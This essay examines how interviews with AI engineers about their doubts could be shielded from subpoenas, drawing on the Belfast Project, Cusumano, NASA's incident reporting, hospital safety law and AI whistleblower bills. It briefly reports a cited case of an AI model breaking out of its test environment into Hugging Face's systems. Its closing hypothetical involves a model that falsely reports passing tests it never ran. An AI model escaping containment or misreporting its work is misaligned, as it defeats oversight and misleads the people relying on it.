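In 2010, Moloney published a book based on the interviews with two men who had died. News reports revealed that Dolours Price, a former member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), had given an interview to a Boston-area university and admitted a part in several killings. One victim was Jean McConville, whom the IRA had abducted in 1972 on suspicion of informing. The British authorities asked the United States for help under a treaty on criminal investigations. In 2011, the university received subpoenas for the interviews with Price and one of the dead men, and then for anything about McConville in the other republican interviews.

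The college handed over the dead man's interviews and fought the demand for the rest. Moloney and Anthony McIntyre, who had conducted the republican interviews, brought their own case, which Lynch rejected for two main reasons. The treaty gave private people no right to block a request. And in *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court had decided that reporters must answer a grand jury's questions even if this breaks a promise to a source. The Court had considered that sources might fear for their jobs or safety, but gave more weight to the public's interest in solving crimes. Lynch reasoned that academics couldn't refuse if reporters couldn't, and wrote that the choice to investigate a crime "is not subject to veto by academic researchers."

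She accepted that the ruling might discourage people from giving interviews, but said the situation could have been avoided. Columbia University's oral historians, for example, apparently tell people that a court may obtain whatever they say. The librarian thought that no paramilitary would have taken part on those terms, and that "their stories would have died with them." If he was right, an honest consent form would have protected the interviewees because they would have refused to take part, which would have ended the project.

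The college did better in its own appeal against a lower court's order to release 85 interviews. In 2013, Judge Torruella held in a second opinion, *In re Request from the United Kingdom*, that judges may review subpoenas issued under the treaty, and that the lower court had included interviews with nothing relevant in them. *Win for History Scholars* (Jaschik, 2013) reported that the final number to be released was 11. The court still refused to give confidential research extra protection, and the other 74 interviews stayed in the library because they were irrelevant to the investigation.

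Prosecutors in Northern Ireland later charged Ivor Bell, a veteran republican, based on recordings they believed to be his. In 2019, the judge excluded the recordings as unreliable, and the jury cleared him. The judge reasoned in part that a promise of secrecy until death frees people to lie and settle scores as well as to tell the truth. An elicitor who protects an engineer completely should consider this when deciding how much to believe.

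### When the other side is a company

The Belfast interviews were about murder, but an engineer's doubts are more likely to interest someone suing for damages. *Cusumano v. Microsoft* (1998), from the same appeals court, is a better precedent for that kind of case. Two business professors had interviewed more than forty current and former employees of Netscape, which made a web browser, for a book about its competition with Microsoft. Microsoft was fighting an antitrust case and demanded the recordings and notes. The court refused because the professors had no part in the dispute, they depended on people trusting them, and Microsoft could question Netscape's staff itself.

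Lynch distinguished this case from the Belfast one because no criminal investigation was at stake. An academic who interviews AI engineers therefore has a fair chance of resisting a private company's demand for the interviews, but a poor chance of resisting a prosecutor's. But the protection in *Cusumano* depends on weighing each side's needs, so nobody can tell an engineer in advance how a judge will decide. The outcome also depends on where the case is heard. *Who's Quashing Who?*, a law journal note, criticises the federal appeals courts for applying the scholar's privilege arbitrarily and calls for a definite ruling.

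American health researchers have a stronger option, a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health, which allows them to refuse most demands for information that identifies participants. Researchers studying how engineers decide to release a model would probably have trouble qualifying for one.

### Two systems that make candour safer

In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a scheme for reporting such incidents, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA took over the reports in 1976 and has run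 the Aviation Safety Reporting System since.

A pilot who files a report puts her name and contact details on a strip at the top. A NASA analyst reads the report and may phone her with questions. NASA then stamps the strip, posts it back to her and removes identifying details from what it keeps. If the FAA later brings a case over the incident, she can use the strip to show that she reported it in time. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence.

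The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which covers hospitals, creates a privilege instead of removing names. Congress passed it in response to a 1999 estimate by the Institute of Medicine that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | NASA, which can't punish pilots | Patient safety organisations, which the federal health department lists |
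| Who reports | Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others | Hospitals, doctors and other care providers |
| What is protected | The FAA can't use the report against the person, and waives most penalties if it arrives within ten days | Reports and analysis prepared for the organisation, which courts and regulators normally can't demand |
| Main exceptions | Accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, signs of incompetence, and people with an FAA violation in the past five years | Medical records, documents kept for other purposes, and evidence of a crime that a judge has reviewed in private and prosecutors can't reasonably get elsewhere |
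| Use | Around 100,000 reports in a typical recent year, and about two million since 1976 | 59 per cent of general acute-care hospitals, according to a 2019 federal survey |
| Evidence of effect | Thousands of safety alerts, but no controlled comparison | 80 per cent of participating hospitals said the feedback had helped prevent harm, but nobody measured how much |

Pilots clearly trust NASA, which says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. It is harder to tell how many accidents their reports have prevented, because although American flying has become far safer since 1976, aircraft, training and warning equipment have improved too. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because reporting is voluntary and the chance to avoid a penalty encourages people to report some mistakes more than others. The hospital figures are weaker evidence, since the hospitals were rating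 a service they had chosen to use.

The aviation rules would suit an engineer who restarted a run with the wrong settings. They would help much less with a release decision, because they excuse only inadvertent mistakes, and an engineer who approves a model despite her doubts has acted deliberately, even if her decision was reasonable. Removing names would also protect people less in AI than in aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a few frontier developers, so colleagues could probably recognise an incident from two or three details.

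The hospital act is a better model for such decisions because it protects analysis and discussion as well as admissions. It also forbids providers from punishing employees who report in good faith. But it would not cover an engineer's original chat messages, just as it doesn't cover a patient's medical record.

### Do the shields hide wrongdoing?

A company could misuse this kind of privilege by putting every embarrassing document into the protected system and telling injured people that nothing is available. In 2004, Florida voters worried about secrecy in medicine passed a constitutional amendment that gave patients access to records of "adverse medical incidents". Hospitals later argued that the federal act overrode the amendment. In 2017, the state's supreme court disagreed and ordered a hospital to give a patient's family its incident reports, because state law already required the hospital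 to keep them. The federal health department had similarly said in 2016 that a hospital can't use the act to protect records that another law requires it to make.

Defenders of the privilege reply that most of these reports would not exist without it. A patient who can't read a nurse's confession is no worse off than if the nurse had stayed silent, and other patients may benefit from the lesson. The Belfast librarian made much the same argument.

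The argument for legal protection is good for records that people would make only under protection, but not for anything the organisation would have written down regardless, such as test results, the names of those who approved a release, and ordinary post-mortems. A law for AI developers could protect only the later interview. A plaintiff could then still use the ordinary records to prove what the company knew, but couldn't use an engineer's attempt to learn from it. Some plaintiffs would lose useful evidence, since an interview can explain a chat message that means little by itself.

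### The law for AI staff in December 2026

Unlike reporting systems, which protect people who help others learn from mistakes, whistleblower laws protect people who accuse or warn, usually by forbidding the employer to retaliate. These laws provide most of the protection AI staff have, but they are a poor substitute for a safe interview.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), approved by the governor on 29 September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who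 uses it needs only a good-faith belief, according to CalMatters, and can recover legal fees after winning a case. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections For Employees In The AI Sector* explains that the company must also send her monthly updates on its investigation.

The act's whistleblower protections cover only some employees and some concerns. It defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who runs pretraining. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's testers, who felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, probably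 could not have claimed a risk of that size. Outside academics are also not on the list of people who can receive a protected report, so the act does not protect an engineer who speaks in an ordinary research interview. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, is also critical, but credits the act with protecting internal reports and requiring companies to tell staff their rights.

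New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

No federal law specifically protects AI staff. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) illustrates the gap with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government, because most laws for private-sector staff cover only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. The paper also describes Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher who risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

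Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect staff who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger, even if nothing illegal has happened. They could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court if it didn't act. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay. Employees couldn't sign these rights away, according to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it has not become law. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, this time including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to adopt and improve the proposals.

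Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and allows them to go public in some cases, such as when there is imminent danger. The directive covers breaches of law rather than dangers in general. It would probably do little for an engineer in San Francisco, because American law governs their employment. The European Commission's AI Office has run a channel for anonymous tips since November 2025.

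### Bills that would raise the stakes

Three proposals in Congress, none of which has become law, could change how much an engineer's doubts matter in court and who gets to hear them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter from the publication Transformer, compares the proposals as they stood on 4 December.

The SAFE AI Act, only a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal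 safety standards. Both would rely on independent organisations for checks that the SAFE AI Act gives to the government.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, also says the act would impose civil penalties, require companies to report incidents, and leave states free to adopt stronger protections.

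Liability rules could encourage or discourage candour, depending on what victims must prove. If they must prove that a developer was careless, an engineer's recorded doubts become more valuable to them, and company lawyers will want fewer interviews. If they must prove only that the model caused the harm, what anyone at the company thought beforehand matters less. The EU's approach is close to the second. Its revised product liability rules, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, cover software and don't require proof of carelessness. But victims must still prove that the product was defective, and courts can order companies to disclose evidence, so an engineer's interview could still be useful to them.

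An engineer might speak more freely to a government evaluator who worked at the next desk and understood the model, but that evaluator could also block the release. The FAA's experience suggests that people admit less to an agency with such powers. A final bill could help by specifying whether evaluators may use an engineer's admissions against her or pass them to plaintiffs.

### The same interview in three settings

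Suppose that two days before a release, an engineer notices that a model sometimes reports passing tests it never ran. She writes "this worries me" in the team chat, can't reproduce the fault, and says nothing at the release meeting. Months later, a customer relies on one of these false reports, loses money and sues. An interviewer now wants to know why she stayed silent. Nobody seems to have created a protected body for AI, so the one in the table is hypothetical, with the same legal protection as a patient safety organisation.

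| | Company lawyers | Outside academic | Protected reporting body |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she can safely say | What happened and what she thought, as far as the customer is concerned, but her employer will hear it | How she judges faults in general, and little about this release | What she thought and why she stayed silent, unless she is describing a crime |
| Who may read it | The lawyers, and anyone the company chooses | The academic, and perhaps the customer's lawyers or a prosecutor | The body's analysts, while everyone else gets a version without names |
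| What could expose it | The company gives up the privilege, or a judge decides that the interview was for business | A subpoena that survives the judge's weighing of both sides' needs | An exception in the law, or details that identify her |
| Value as a record of know-how | Low, because using it for training weakens the claim to privilege | Good on general judgement, weak on difficult cases | Good for lessons that other companies can use, weaker on technical detail |

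The customer's lawyers can get the chat message in all three settings, and can ask the engineer under oath whether she was worried. The protected body keeps only her later explanation out of the case. But the next engineer needs that explanation. The first engineer may have assumed that someone more senior had read the message, or feared looking foolish because she couldn't reproduce the fault, and a company could fix either problem.

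Until a legislature creates such a body, the company's lawyers should handle interviews about a harm that may lead to a lawsuit, even though other engineers will learn very little from them. An academic can ask about older decisions and near misses, where a lawsuit is less likely, and should warn engineers before recording that a court might order the notes released. Engineers with doubts about a current release may also want their own lawyer, since the company's lawyers represent the company.

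A developer can remove one of the risks without waiting for Congress by promising in writing not to discipline or dismiss anyone for what they say in a know-how interview, with exceptions for crimes and deliberate sabotage. The promise wouldn't stop a subpoena, but many engineers probably worry more about being punished at work than about legal proceedings.
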